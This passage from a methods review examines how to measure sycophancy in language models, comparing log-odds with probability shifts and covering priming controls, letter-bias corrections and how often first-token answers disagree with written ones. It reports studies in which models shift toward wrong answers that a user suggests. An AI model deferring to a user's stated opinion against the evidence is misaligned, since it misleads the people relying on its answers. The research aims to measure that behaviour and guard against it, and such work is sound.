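Another justification for using log-odds is that the cue can be treated as evidence. Suppose a user is 7.4 times as likely to guess B when B is correct as when it is wrong. Bayes' rule then multiplies the odds of B by 7.4, whatever they were beforehand, which adds 2 to the log-odds. A reader who gives the guess the same weight on every question would therefore shift by 2 on easy and hard questions alike. *Forbidden Facts* (2023), a study of how Llama 2 handles competing instructions, uses this interpretation and calls the change in log-odds a log Bayes factor. In its example, a prediction goes from 99% to 99.9999%. The probability rises by less than one point and its logarithm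 by only 0.01, but the odds rise from 99:1 to nearly 1,000,000:1, a log-odds shift of 9.2.

How serious the objection is depends on the model's starting probabilities. *Rule vs. Consequence* (2026) studies moral judgments by comparing the total probability of "acceptable", "yes" and their capitalized forms with that of "unacceptable", "no" and theirs. The paper uses log-odds because the first group had a probability below 0.1 on 59% of the examples, which it argues would make shifts in probability negligible. However, a probability that starts just under 0.1 can still shift substantially, as the table shows. The argument holds only for examples that start far lower, at 0.001 or less.

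Log-odds also have weaknesses. Heimersheim and Nanda trust the logit difference most when measures disagree, but they warn that a rise in favour of the correct answer may only mean that the incorrect one has become less probable. Indiscriminate damage to a model can cause such a rise when the incorrect answer was ahead, because it pushes the probabilities toward uniform. A cue can distort the measure in the same way when the correct answer is ahead. In a four-option question, suppose a confusing sentence lowers the correct option from 0.97 to 0.40 and raises each of the other three from 0.01 to 0.20. The log-odds shift toward the option the sentence names is 3.9, and the probability delta is +0.19, but the two wrong options it does not name shift by the same amounts. Comparing the named option with the unnamed ones guards against this on either scale. *Answer, Assemble, Ace* (2024), a study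 of how models answer multiple-choice questions, gives another reason to consider probabilities as well: they can be compared between models, which often have different absolute logit scales.

### Lead and push across 13 checkpoints

Yao and colleagues designed their study to separate how far a cue moves a model from how strongly the model already favored its answer. They tested 13 checkpoints (versions of a model saved at particular stages of training) from five lineages: OLMo-2, Llama-3.1, Tülu-3, Qwen2.5 and Mistral. All have 7 or 8 billion parameters. Every lineage has a base model and a released version. OLMo-2 and Tülu-3 also have intermediate checkpoints from supervised fine-tuning and direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on people's choices between pairs of replies. Tülu-3 starts from the Llama-3.1 base model.

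Each question appeared once without a cue and then with 40 different cues, each naming the correct option in one version and a wrong option in another, for a total of 81 prompts. The questions came from four datasets, including 1,140 from MMLU, 20 for each subject. From the probabilities at the answer slot they calculated:

lead = ln p(own answer | neutral) − ln p(target | neutral)

remaining lead = ln p(own answer | biased) − ln p(target | biased)

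push = lead − remaining lead

The paper calls the lead a "gap". In both lines, "own answer" means the model's top answer under the neutral prompt. In the planet example from the previous section, C had a probability of 0.70 and B had 0.15 without the cue, so C's lead was 1.54. With the cue, they had 0.48 and 0.42, so the lead fell to 0.13. The push was 1.41, slightly too small to make B the top answer.

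A flip to the cued answer requires a push at least as large as the original answer's lead. A push that large doesn't guarantee a flip, because a third option may overtake both the original answer and the cued one, though Yao and colleagues found this to be rare. A model may flip less often because cues move it less or because it started with larger leads, and the flip rate alone can't distinguish between the two.

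To hold the lead constant, they took the questions that a checkpoint answered correctly without a cue, ranked them by the correct answer's lead over the target, and divided them into five equal strata. For each stratum, they calculated the mean push and the flip rate and plotted both against the median lead. This makes it possible to compare two checkpoints at equal leads, and two cues on exactly the same questions.

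Training after the base stage multiplied the top-ranked option's typical lead over the second by about 2 to 20, depending on the lineage and dataset. In OLMo-2 the lead grew at every stage. In Tülu-3 it grew through supervised fine-tuning and DPO but did not change between DPO and the final release. Accuracy on MMLU rose by at most a few points. On that dataset, the released models gave their answers a median probability between 0.89 and 1.0, although they were right only 57% to 71% of the time.

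For the cue "I think the answer is X", the lead grew several-fold from the loosest stratum to the firmest, while the push changed by a factor of two or three at most. A roughly constant push can overturn a small lead but not a large one, so the flip rate dropped sharply toward the firmest stratum. A checkpoint's overall flip rate therefore depends mostly on how large its leads are. The post-trained models flipped less often than their base models, even though the cue did not push them less.

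Suppose that on a two-option question, the non-target answer leads by 1 in log-odds in a base model and by 6 in its tuned version, and the same cue shifts each model by 2 toward the target. The target's probability rises from 0.27 to 0.73 in the base model and from 0.002 to 0.018 in the tuned one. The deltas are 46 points and 1.6 points, and only the base model's answer flips. So the mean delta depends on the lead, as the flip rate does. This dependence is acceptable if the aim is to predict sampled answers, because users of the tuned model would receive the target answer far less often. But it would be wrong to conclude that the tuned model had learned to give the cue less weight, since the cue shifts the log-odds equally in both models.

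The relative strength of the cues was also largely in place before tuning. Yao and colleagues ranked the cues by mean push and selected ten comparisons, such as a user's insistence against a hedged guess. Across five lineages and four datasets, the direction was the same in the base model and its released descendant for 196 of 200 comparisons. In the base models, the strongest and weakest cues differed by only a logit or two. Tuning widened that range several-fold in OLMo-2, Qwen2.5 and Mistral but left it about the same in models descended from Llama-3.1.

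Two controls make it less likely that the pattern is an artefact of the prompt format or of small models. Yao and colleagues ran every checkpoint both as plain text and in a chat template. The tuned Llama, Tülu and OLMo models had similar leads in both formats, so their firmness did not come from the template. Qwen2.5 and Mistral were firmer in the chat template, where Mistral's lead rose from 5–8 logits to 14–16. Yao and colleagues also tested larger Llama and Qwen models, up to 72 billion parameters, and found a similar pattern. Base models' leads stayed between 2 and 5 logits at every size, and the 70-billion-parameter Llama base model was less firm than the tuned 8-billion-parameter one. The user's plain guess shifted Llama models by 2 to 4 logits at both sizes.

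There is independent support for the split between lead and push. De Marez, De Bruyne and Daelemans (2026), in *Decomposing Factual Sycophancy in Language Models*, tested 56 models from six families with two-option questions. They kept only questions on which the model preferred the correct answer to begin with, and averaged over both positions of that answer. Eight kinds of cue that endorsed a wrong answer produced flip rates between 17% and 55%, and five that used social framing without endorsing an answer stayed below 1%. To compare two models after a cue, they wrote the difference between their remaining leads as a sum:

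difference in remaining lead = difference in original lead + difference in the cue's shift

The cue's shift counts as negative when it moves the model toward the wrong answer. Instruction tuning improved resistance mainly through the first term. Small tuned models could be less robust than their base versions, but large ones were usually more robust. De Marez and colleagues also found that larger tuned models were less sensitive to cues, whereas Yao and colleagues found no decline in the push with size.

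A difference in method may contribute to that disagreement. De Marez and colleagues warn that a more confident model may shift further in logits under the same pressure because all its logits are larger. If a model's logits all doubled, every lead and every push would double, and no top answer would change. They therefore recalculated the shifts, dividing them by the standard deviation of each model's own leads. Yao and colleagues report raw pushes without this adjustment, so a larger push after tuning need not mean that the model gives the cue more weight. But scaling up all the logits equally cannot explain the lower flip rates they report, because it would not change any flips, so tuning must have raised the leads by more than the pushes.

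Other studies that count changed answers reach a different conclusion about base models. Gupta, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases*, report that base models generally "cave much less" than tuned ones. Yao and colleagues respond that base models already rank the sources, but that answer counts do not reveal this ranking. The choice of scale can't fully explain the disagreement, because Yao and colleagues also found higher flip rates in base models when the cue came before the question. The cues also differed. Gupta and colleagues included wrongly labelled worked examples and invented earlier replies by the assistant, and Yao and colleagues found that tuned models give way more than base models when the user objects after an answer.

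### Why log-odds do not pool like probabilities

A researcher who prefers log-odds still has to decide when to average. One option is to calculate a log-odds shift for each question and take the mean. Another is to average the probabilities first and calculate one log-odds shift from the two averages. These methods give different log-odds shifts, often very different ones, although the order of averaging doesn't affect plain probability differences.

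In the three-question example, the mean of the separate log-odds shifts is 2.04. The averaged probabilities are 0.460 and 0.533, a log-odds shift of only 0.29. Both calculations are correct, but the first gives the shift on a typical question and the second gives the shift in the pool of all answers.

Statisticians call this property non-collapsibility and know it mainly from medical trials. In *Making apples from oranges*, Daniel, Zhang and Farewell (2020) construct a trial in which a treatment multiplies the odds of an outcome by exactly 10 for every patient. The treatment raises the probability from 0.047 to 0.332 for one kind of patient, and from 0.881 to 0.987 for another. When they average the probabilities over all patients and then compare the odds, the ratio is about 1.6. This discrepancy arises even with random assignment and an arbitrarily large sample, because the curve that converts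 log-odds into probabilities flattens at both ends, so patients who start near 0 or 1 add little to the average change.

The same arithmetic applies if the "patients" are questions and the "treatment" is a cue. A cue could multiply the target's odds by 10 on every question and still multiply the odds in the pooled answers by only 1.6. The target's share would rise from 50% to 61.5%, and the mean change in its probability across questions would be the same 11.5 points. Two test sets can therefore yield different pooled odds ratios for a cue that multiplies the odds on every question by the same factor, merely because one set has more questions with extreme probabilities.

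How much this matters depends on how common the outcome is. Pearce (2026), in *Collapsibility in case-control studies*, gives a milder example in which exposure doubles the risk of a disease for both men and women, so the risk ratio is 2.00 for each sex and for everyone together. The odds ratio is 2.67 for men and 2.25 for women, and it is 2.43 when the two groups are pooled but 2.50 after adjusting for sex. Pearce considers the problem trivial for rare diseases and serious only where the odds are high in at least some groups, which he regards as unusual in epidemiology. This is common in multiple-choice tests, because a successful cue makes the target the most probable answer on some questions while its probability stays close to zero on others.

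The pooled probability difference equals the average of the differences on each question, but probability differences have the floor and ceiling described earlier. Jann and Karlson (2023) discuss the same conflict in social statistics. Average effects on a probability must be small for very likely or very unlikely events. Odds ratios avoid that limit but are not comparable between models that adjust for different variables. As a compromise, they propose a "marginal odds ratio", which expresses the effect on a whole population in terms of odds. In the three-question example, the pooled log-odds shift of 0.29 is the logarithm of such a ratio, 1.34. This ratio can be compared with the pooled ratio for another cue on the same questions, but it does not show how much the cue shifted the log-odds on any one question.

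### Matching the scale to the question

The mean probability delta, calculated at the temperature the product uses, is the right measure of how much a cue changes the answers people receive. If the product always takes the most probable token, the right measure is the net change in top answers. Either result applies only to the mix of questions tested, and almost any cue will look harmless if the model strongly favors one answer to every question in the test.

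The log-odds shift is more informative about how strongly a model responds to a cue, because it does not automatically shrink near probabilities of 0 and 1. However, a few very improbable targets can dominate its plain mean, as question 1 did. Reporting the push within groups of equal lead reduces this problem, as would using a median. Comparisons between models also need to account for differences in logit scale, for example with the standardization that De Marez and colleagues use.

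If the probability of a target answer to one question rises from 0.0001 to 0.01, the mean change in probability across the test barely moves, and the question doesn't count as a changed answer. But if users ask that question a million times, the expected number of target answers rises from 100 to 10,000. When the target answer is a dangerous recommendation, the question's two probabilities matter more than any average across the test.

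## What else moves the probability

Four things affect the size of the probability delta when a prompt includes the cue "I think the answer is B". One is deference, meaning that the model gives weight to the user's opinion. The cue also repeats the letter B, and language models tend to favour tokens that have already appeared in the prompt, an effect known as priming. The extra line of text may disturb the answer regardless of its content. Finally, the model may already prefer the letter B or the second option in the list, which changes how far a cue of a given strength can move the probability.

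These distinctions don't affect a count of how many answers change, because the user gets the wrong planet whether the cause is priming or sycophancy. They matter when a researcher calls the change sycophancy or tries to reduce it. As andrejfsantos points out, a method that makes a model less sycophantic may do nothing about priming.

### Priming by mention

*Llama See, Llama Do* (Niu, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) measured priming in GPT-2 XL and four Llama models. They gave each model an unfinished sentence such as "Greece is located on the continent of", sometimes with another sentence or a single random word in front of it. Any word in the earlier text became more probable as the next token, even a random one like "Promotion". Such words typically started with a probability between 0.00001 and 0.001, and the earlier mention could multiply it by 10 to 100. Switching off a small share of the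 models' attention heads, the components that carry information between positions in the text, removed most of the effect.

The meaning of the earlier text also affected the probability. A false statement, such as "Japan is in Africa", raised the probability of its last word more than a true statement did.

These results don't show how strongly a cue primes an answer letter. All four letters appear in the option list, so a cue that mentions B repeats a letter that is already in the prompt. A letter that starts at a probability of 0.15 also can't rise tenfold, because a probability can't exceed 1.

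Arvin's results for GPT-4.1-nano show why sycophancy is hard to distinguish from priming without a control. An option's probability tended to rise when the student mentioned that option and fall when the student mentioned others, regardless of its starting value. Arvin interprets this as support for sycophancy, but priming predicts the same pattern, and none of the prompts mentioned an option without suggesting it.

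### Splitting a loss of accuracy into parts

In the course project on Mistral 7B Instruct, andrejfsantos compared an opinion with its unfinished version and tested sentences that mentioned an option in an unrelated context. One described the sleek storefront of a shop called "Answer A". A control version replaced the label with a placeholder, naming the shop "Answer Now".

| Line added before the question | Accuracy |
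|---|---|
| None | 75% |
| "I think the answer is" and a wrong option | 40.7% |
| The same opening words with no option | 74.2% |
| Unrelated sentence that mentions an option | 56.3% |
| Unrelated sentence with a placeholder | 68.3% |

The unrelated mention lowered the probability by 12 points more than its placeholder version did, and the author uses this difference as an estimate of priming. Subtracting it and the 0.8 points due to the opening words from the total drop of 34.3 points leaves 21.5, so the author attributes about 22 of the 34 points to sycophancy.

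This is a useful demonstration, but it covers one small model, and the subtraction assumes that the effects on accuracy add up, which they don't. Suppose priming shifts the log-odds toward a wrong option by 1 and deference shifts them by 1.5. If the correct answer leads by 2, neither effect changes the answer alone, but together they do, and the subtraction attributes the whole loss to sycophancy. If the correct answer leads by only 0.5, either effect is enough, and the subtraction attributes the whole loss to priming. The true share could therefore be higher or lower than 22 of 34. Measuring log-odds shifts would avoid this problem if the two effects add on that scale.

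The estimate also assumes that a label primes the answer as strongly in a sentence about a shop as it does in an opinion. There is reason to doubt this, because false statements had a stronger effect than true ones in experiments by Niu and colleagues.

The placeholder rows show that the disturbance from added text depends on the text. The sentences about shops and friends lowered the probability by 6.7 points without naming any option, about eight times the drop from the unfinished opinion. Instructions can also disturb a measurement. In *Are You Sure You're Sure?*, Gupta, Jindal and colleagues (2026) put the instruction to reply with only a letter either in the original question or in the user's later objection. On the same 36 questions, moving it into the original question raised the rate at which Qwen2.5-3B gave up correct answers by 19 points and lowered the rate for Qwen3-4B by 7.8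 points. The wording of the two instructions differed slightly, but that alone would not easily explain the opposite effects.

### The bare-mention control

Yao and colleagues controlled for priming more directly, using the cue "One of the listed options is B." This names an option without recommending it, and the same statement would be true of any other option in the list. They compared the cue's push (how much it reduces the original answer's log-odds lead) with the pushes of other cues on questions that the model had answered correctly.

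A sentence that merely mentioned the letter B produced between half and all of the shift produced by a professor's statement that the answer was B, and between a third and three quarters of the shift from the strongest cue, "I insist the answer is B". So a large part of what looks like respect for a professor also occurs when a sentence merely mentions the letter. Even a stranger "who gets these things wrong almost every time" made the option he named more probable.

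The effect beyond that of a bare mention varies between models. In the base models, an unreliable stranger's opinion had about the same effect as a mention, while a professor's opinion or the user's plain opinion added roughly one logit. After tuning, the professor's and user's opinions added two to four logits over a mention in OLMo-2, Qwen2.5 and Mistral, but stayed near the base model's level in the Llama-3.1 family. Tuning also produced a penalty for the unreliable stranger's opinion, which was only 0.2 logits in the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 chat model but 3.6 to 4.3 in the versions with 14 to 72 billion parameters. Priming can't explain that penalty, because the letter appears in both the stranger's opinion and the bare mention.

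Merely mentioning that B is one of the options may hint that B is correct. People seldom point this out without a reason, and a model trained on human text may respond to that. Subtracting the shift caused by the mention would then remove some deference along with the priming. Another sentence from the bank that Yao and colleagues used might be a better test of pure repetition: "I drew one of the letters out of a hat and got B." It gives a reason for naming B that has no bearing on the correct answer.

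A comparison between two cues can be reversed if only one of them names an answer. SycEval, a benchmark of how models respond to objections, found more sycophancy when the objection came before the model's answer than when it came after. Gupta, Jindal and colleagues noticed that at the two weakest of its four levels of pressure, only the early objection named an alternative answer. They wrote a late objection that also named one. On multiple-choice questions, this raised the share of replies matching the user's suggestion by 14.1 percentage points for Qwen3-4B, 45.7 for Qwen2.5-3B and 48.9 for Llama-3.1-8B. When both objections named an answer, the late one had the stronger effect in three of five comparisons, two of which used free-form replies. The added words were "I think the answer is" followed by the option, so these figures combine priming with deference.

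### Why letter preference cancels in log-odds

Subtracting the neutral probability from the biased one removes only part of a standing letter preference, but on the log-odds scale the preference can cancel completely. Suppose the logit for each option x is the sum of a score for its content, c, and a bonus for its letter, b, and the cue adds a push, k:

neutral logit of x = c_x + b_x

biased logit of x = c_x + b_x + k_x

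The log-odds of target x against another option y are the difference between their logits:

neutral log-odds = (c_x − c_y) + (b_x − b_y)

biased log-odds = (c_x − c_y) + (b_x − b_y) + (k_x − k_y)

log-odds shift = k_x − k_y

The letter bonuses cancel exactly in a logit delta but not in a probability delta, because they change the starting probability, which affects how far the cue can shift it. The table shows a two-option question where the contents of both options are equally plausible to the model and the cue raises the target's logit by 1.

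| Letter bonus of the target | Neutral probability | Biased probability | Delta in points | Log-odds shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.12 | 0.27 | +15 | 1 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.73 | +23 | 1 |
| +2 | 0.88 | 0.95 | +7 | 1 |

The same cue raises the target answer's probability by 23 percentage points from even odds, but by only 7 when the target's letter already has a 2-logit advantage. An experiment whose cues mostly named the letter the model already favours would therefore make the model look much less suggestible than it is.

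The letter preference cancels only if it stays constant. If a confusing line strengthens it, the change in b becomes part of the measured shift. Priming does not cancel, because it occurs only under the biased prompt and is therefore part of k.

### Rotating the options and the targets

The usual remedy for letter and order preference is to average over several option orders. With four options, four orders are enough to put each option on each letter once. The cue has to follow the content, so if Saturn moves from B to C, the cue must name C. Across the whole test, the cues should name each letter equally often so that an average doesn't depend on one letter.

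Rotation makes the comparison fair, but it doesn't restore the delta that a model without a letter preference would have. In the two-option example, the preference adds 2 to the target's log-odds in one order and subtracts 2 in the other. The deltas are 7 and 15 points, and their average is 11, about half the 23 points expected without the preference. The 11-point average predicts the shift in sampled answers when the order varies. To estimate the cue's effect without the letter preference, a researcher can average the log-odds over the two orders before converting them to probabilities. The averages are 0 under the neutral prompt and 1 under the biased one, which gives a delta of 23 points.

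Another approach is to drop questions where the order of the options changes the model's answer. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) keeps only questions that the model answers correctly both before and after the options swap places. The model's letter preference still affects the probabilities on the remaining questions, and the screening tends to select questions on which the correct answer has a large lead. Fewer of those answers will flip, so the flip rate isn't comparable with one from an unscreened test.

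### Estimating the preference and removing it

Running every question in every order multiplies the computation needed, so some methods estimate the preference once and correct for it. *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors* (2023) found that models' sensitivity to option order came mainly from a preference for particular letters, with position in the list a smaller and less regular cause. The paper introduced PriDe, which treats the observed probability of a letter as the product of a letter preference and a content term. As *Mitigating Selection Bias in Large Language Models via Permutation-Aware GRPO* (2026) describes it, PriDe runs a small set of questions in rotated orders, estimates the preference on each question, and averages the estimates. It then runs every other question in only one order, divides each letter's probability by the estimated preference, and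 rescales the results to sum to 1.

Rotation separates the preference for a label from the preference for the content under it. If label A leads label B by 2.5 in log-odds, and by 1.5 after their contents swap places, the average of 2 is the preference for label A. The remaining 0.5 is the lead of the content that started under A.

*RBCorr* (Bhatt and Ivanova, 2026) uses a simpler correction that needs no rotation. It calculates the mean log-probability of each answer token over about 100 questions, then subtracts those means from the log-probabilities on all other questions. Each answer is correct equally often in the 100 questions, so the means should be about equal if the model has no preference.

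In tests of 12 open models from the Falcon3, Gemma3 and Llama-3.1 families, all of the models leaned moderately toward "No" on yes-no questions. Preferences among the four letters in MMLU were weaker, and larger or instruction-tuned models usually spread their answers more evenly. The correction helped more where the preference was stronger. On the yes-no version of bAbI, a reading test, it raised the accuracy of the Llama-3.1-8B base model from 59.0% to 87.9%. On each of four groups of MMLU subjects, it changed that model's accuracy by less than one point. In social science, where the preference was already small, it made the spread of answers slightly less even.

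The corrections rarely worked outside the setting in which Bhatt and Ivanova estimated them. The researchers counted a transfer as successful if it kept at least 80% of both the accuracy gain and the reduction in bias. Only 10% of transfers to another model or prompt format met that standard, compared with 22% of transfers to another dataset.

That result suggests that, in a cue experiment, a correction estimated on the neutral prompt may not fit the biased one, although adding a single line changes a prompt much less than switching between the formats compared there, for example by including two solved examples. Estimating the correction separately on the biased prompts can remove the effect the researcher wants to measure. If the cue always names B, the mean log-probability of B includes the cue's effect, and subtracting the mean removes it. To prevent this, the cues in the calibration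 questions need to name each letter equally often. Subtracting the same correction under both prompts leaves a log-odds shift unchanged, so using that measure also avoids the problem.

### Yes-no questions

Many sycophancy tests ask the model to agree or disagree with a claim, so a preference for one of those answers can look like deference. Swapping the options is not enough to detect this preference, because "yes" is a particular word, has a place in the printed list, and affirms something. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (Huang, 2026) separated these three influences using moral dilemmas. It asked models whether they approved of an action and whether they opposed it, with either "yes" or "no" printed first. Other versions replaced the words with neutral labels such as A and B. The experiment used about 1.35 million sampled answers from ten commercial models, at several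 reasoning settings.

Huang measured the bias as the probability of endorsing an action when "yes" endorses it minus the probability when "no" endorses it. A consistent model scores 0, and the extremes are −1 and +1. Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning scored −0.91 when "yes" was printed first, which is close to always answering "no". Based on a comparison of the two printed orders, −0.70 of this came from a preference for the word "no" and −0.21 from a preference for the option printed last. These components imply a score of −0.49 when "no" is printed first.

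GPT-5.6-Luna, also without reasoning, scored only −0.08 and would pass an ordinary check, but with neutral labels it favored whichever label affirmed the proposition, with a score of +0.42. A yes-no format can hide such a preference because "yes" is both the word and the affirmation, so a preference against the word can offset a preference for affirming.

Huang notes that a preference for affirming is not sycophancy, since no user in these prompts has expressed a view. A test that counts "Agree" answers without a neutral prompt for comparison would count this preference as sycophancy. One safeguard is to word half the claims so that siding with the user requires the answer "Disagree".

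The biases were largest on dilemmas where the model was close to undecided, and they nearly disappeared where it strongly favoured one side. A small average can therefore mean either that wording has little influence or that the test contains few close decisions. For GPT-5.4-mini without reasoning, 17 of 18 dilemmas were close, so Huang considers its bias genuinely small. Gemini 3 Flash had only three close dilemmas, and its flat average combined two opposing biases, one toward "no" and one toward the first option.

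### A set of control prompts

Comparing a neutral prompt with a biased one can't distinguish deference from priming or from the effect of adding text, so the table includes a few more prompts that can. Its sentences come from the bank used by Yao and colleagues. The log-odds are invented, except in the first and last rows, which match the planet example, where C had a probability of 0.70 and B had 0.15 before the cue.

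| Line before the question | Log-odds of B against C | Shift from neutral |
|---|---|---|
| None | −1.54 | 0 |
| "It matters to me that this is answered correctly." | −1.50 | +0.04 |
| "One of the listed options is B." | −0.80 | +0.74 |
| "I think the answer is B." | −0.13 | +1.41 |

An extra line alone causes a shift of 0.04, mentioning B adds 0.70, and the opinion adds a further 0.67. This last figure is the best estimate of deference, so less than half of the total shift would count as sycophancy.

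The filler line should be about as long as the cue. Gupta, Jindal and colleagues matched theirs to within one token. The random draw from a hat can check whether merely mentioning a letter acts as a hint. "I think the answer is not B" is also a useful control, because repeating the letter makes B more probable while deference to the user makes it less probable. If B still becomes more probable, the repetition has outweighed the user's opinion. A cue can also name the option's text, as in "I think the answer is Saturn", to avoid repeating the letter whose probability the researcher measures.

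In a conversation, the neutral version also needs a second turn, because asking again may itself change the answer. The control in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) keeps the model's earlier answer and the second request for a verdict, and removes only the line that applies pressure.

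## How often the first-token answer and the written answer disagree

A mean probability delta predicts the answers people will receive only if the letter a model ranks first is also the option it writes. The mismatch rate measures how often the two differ:

mismatch rate = questions on which the top-ranked letter differs from the written answer ÷ all questions

On the planet question, there is a mismatch if a model gives C the highest probability of the four letters but then writes, "The fastest of these is Saturn, so I'd pick B." A refusal normally counts as a mismatch too, because ranking the letters always produces an option, but the written reply doesn't choose one.

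The two methods can have the same accuracy even when their answers often differ. Suppose the top-ranked letter and the written answer differ on 20 of 100 questions, and the letter is right on ten of them and the written answer on the other ten. Both methods then have the same accuracy. A low mismatch rate is more informative than equal accuracy because it also limits how much the methods can differ in how often they return each answer. If the rate is 5%, they can't differ by more than five percentage points in accuracy, or in how often they return B.

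When the software decodes greedily from the position where the researcher read the probabilities, a mismatch can arise in only two ways. Either the most probable token isn't an option letter, so the reply opens with something else and reaches its answer later, or it is a letter but the reply doesn't settle on that option. (This assumes that the researcher looked up the same token for each letter that the model writes, with or without a space in front.)

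### Chat models of early 2024

In February 2024, Wang and colleagues compared first-token and written answers for six chat models: Llama 2 Chat with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, two versions of Mistral 7B Instruct, and Mixtral 8x7B Instruct. They took 414 questions on public issues from the Pew survey set that Santurkar and colleagues compiled, asked each question with its options in ten random orders, and averaged the mismatch rates. The models used greedy decoding.

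A fine-tuned classifier identified the option chosen in each written answer, and it made too few errors to explain much of the mismatch. String matching would have been too inaccurate for some models. It correctly identified the chosen option in only 25% of replies from the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2.

Wang and colleagues used four wordings of the instruction. In the loosest, they asked the model to select one of the listed options. In one stricter wording, they also asked it to give only a single letter, and in another, to start its answer with a letter. In the fourth, they showed the expected format with a dummy question, whose options were "Option 1", "Option 2" and "Option 3", followed by "Answer: C".

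On the opinion questions, the mismatch rate fell with size across the Llama 2 models, from 66.2% at 7 billion parameters to 13.3% at 70 billion. The Mistral models generally had lower rates. Asking the model to start its reply with a letter, rather than just to choose an option, lowered the rate for every model except the newer Mistral 7B.

Refusals explain a large part of these mismatches, but not all. The smallest Llama 2 model refused most often, on 51.4% of questions. If 51.4% was its highest refusal rate across the four wordings, at least 15 of its 66 percentage points of mismatch had some other cause. Raising the temperature lowered both the mismatch rate and the refusal rate, even though sampling at a higher temperature picks less probable answers more often. This suggests that the drop in refusals outweighed the added randomness.

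Wang and colleagues then tested MMLU with the instruction to give only a single letter.

| Model | Mismatch rate | Accuracy of written answers | Accuracy of top-ranked letters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 51.4% | 41.0% | 34.9% |
| Llama 2 13B | 35.3% | 47.6% | 40.2% |
| Llama 2 70B | 13.2% | 55.6% | 53.9% |
| Mistral 7B v0.1 | 15.1% | 52.0% | 51.2% |
| Mistral 7B v0.2 | 10.2% | 53.6% | 53.2% |
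| Mixtral 8x7B | 9.0% | 66.3% | 65.9% |

The smallest Llama 2's top-ranked letter differed from its written answer on 51.4% of questions. A random guess among four letters would differ 75% of the time, so the top-ranked letter was better than chance but still a poor guide to the written answer. Mixtral's first-token and written answers differ on 9% of questions, but their accuracies differ by only 0.4 points because the disagreements that raise accuracy nearly offset those that lower it.

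Ranking the letters understated every model's accuracy, generally by more where the mismatch rate was higher. But Llama 2 70B had a lower mismatch rate than Mistral 7B v0.1 and a larger accuracy gap (1.7 points against 0.8), and the gap was larger for Llama 2 13B (7.4 points) than for Llama 2 7B (6.1 points). Refusals may have narrowed the gap for Llama 2 7B. It refused every question in MMLU's moral scenarios subject, so its written answers scored zero there, while its letters could still be right by chance. The subject makes up about 6% of the test, so guessing a quarter of it correctly would add about 1.5 points to the letters' accuracy.

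### The rate depends on the prompt and the test

In *Beyond Probabilities*, also from February 2024, Lyu, Wu and Aji reached a similar general conclusion but ranked the models differently. They tested ten open models on MMLU; TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions; and Belebele, a multilingual reading test. They reported how often the two answers agreed, so subtracting their MMLU figures from 100% gives disagreement rates to compare with those above.

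| Chat model | Mismatch on MMLU, Wang and colleagues | Mismatch on MMLU, Lyu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 51.4% | 18.6% |
| Llama 2 13B | 35.3% | 23.8% |
| Llama 2 70B | 13.2% | 15.5% |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 15.1% (v0.1), 10.2% (v0.2) | 60.8% |

In one study the small Llama 2 looks unreliable and Mistral looks safe, and in the other the results are reversed. Different prompts may explain this. To read the first-token answer, Lyu and colleagues ended the prompt with "The correct answer is", whereas Wang and colleagues ended the user's message with "Answer:". After "is", a colon, a bracket or the text of an option is as natural as a bare letter, and models may differ in which they favour. Lyu and colleagues also describe the written condition only as a response to the question, so their first-token and written answers may have come from different prompts. A mismatch rate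 measured with one prompt is weak evidence of the same model's rate with another.

The mismatch rate also varies between tests. For Mistral 7B Instruct, it was 60.8% on MMLU, 52.1% on TruthfulQA and 16.7% on Belebele. To check whether the disagreements were random guesses on questions the models couldn't answer, Lyu and colleagues compared the correct answers separately. Agreement on MMLU rose from 84.5% to 89.8% for the largest Llama 2 chat model and from 39.2% to 44.5% for Mistral, so guessing seems to explain only a small part of the disagreement. Ranking the full text of each option instead of its letter increased agreement with the written answers on MMLU for Mistral but reduced it for all three Llama 2 chat models.

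In April 2024, Wang, Hu and colleagues again tested three of the earlier models on MMLU in *Look at the Text*, and added Google's Gemma 7B. Gemma had the highest mismatch rate of the four, at 56.8%. Its written answers were right 50.8% of the time and its top-ranked letters 30.2% of the time, not far above the 25% expected from guessing. *Look at the Text* reports a written accuracy of 43.1% for Llama 2 7B, compared with 41.0% in *My Answer is C*. Both papers report a letter accuracy of 34.9% for that model.

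*Look at the Text* mainly examined whether first-token answers or written answers are steadier when the prompt changes in ways that shouldn't matter. The researchers introduced typos, scrambled letters within words, swapped words, and shuffled the options. They measured steadiness by the entropy of the answers over repeated runs, which is 0 if the model always gives the same answer and 1 if it splits evenly between two.

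| Model | Mismatch rate | Entropy with typos (letters / written) | Entropy with shuffled options (letters / written) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | 56.8% | 0.60 / 0.40 | 0.87 / 0.56 |
| Llama 2 7B | 51.4% | 0.63 / 0.40 | 1.04 / 0.68 |
| Llama 2 13B | 35.3% | 0.53 / 0.33 | 0.96 / 0.62 |
| Mistral 7B v0.2 | 10.2% | 0.32 / 0.34 | 0.52 / 0.52 |

Written answers were clearly steadier than first-token answers for the three models with high mismatch rates. Mistral's were no steadier, which is unsurprising because its written and first-token answers matched on nine questions out of ten. Adding three options ("No correct answer", "Refuse" and "I don't know") produced the same pattern. It changed the first-token answers of the Llama 2 and Gemma models on up to nearly 70% of questions, considerably more than it changed their written answers. It changed about a quarter of Mistral's answers by either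 method. In the two models with mismatch rates above 50%, written answers also depended less on the option letter than PriDe-corrected first-token answers did.

However, steadiness isn't always a good sign, because a model that refuses a question in every option order is perfectly steady. Llama 2 7B refused all 895 questions on moral scenarios, so its written answers had a letter-bias score of zero, the best possible. Its steadiness elsewhere may also be partly due to refusals. This is less of a concern for Gemma, which rarely gave an answer outside the listed options.

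### Four causes of mismatch

Wang and colleagues gave a model a survey question about how American universities compare with those of other developed countries. They requested only a single letter, but the model began with "Sure!" and a clause about the information provided before choosing "C. Above average".

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the first token of the reply is "Sure" with probability 0.97, B with 0.012 and C with 0.008. Comparing only the letters gives B as the first-token answer, but the model almost never starts its reply with a letter. After it writes "Sure! I would answer:", it computes new probabilities that take those words into account, and C may then be more likely than B.

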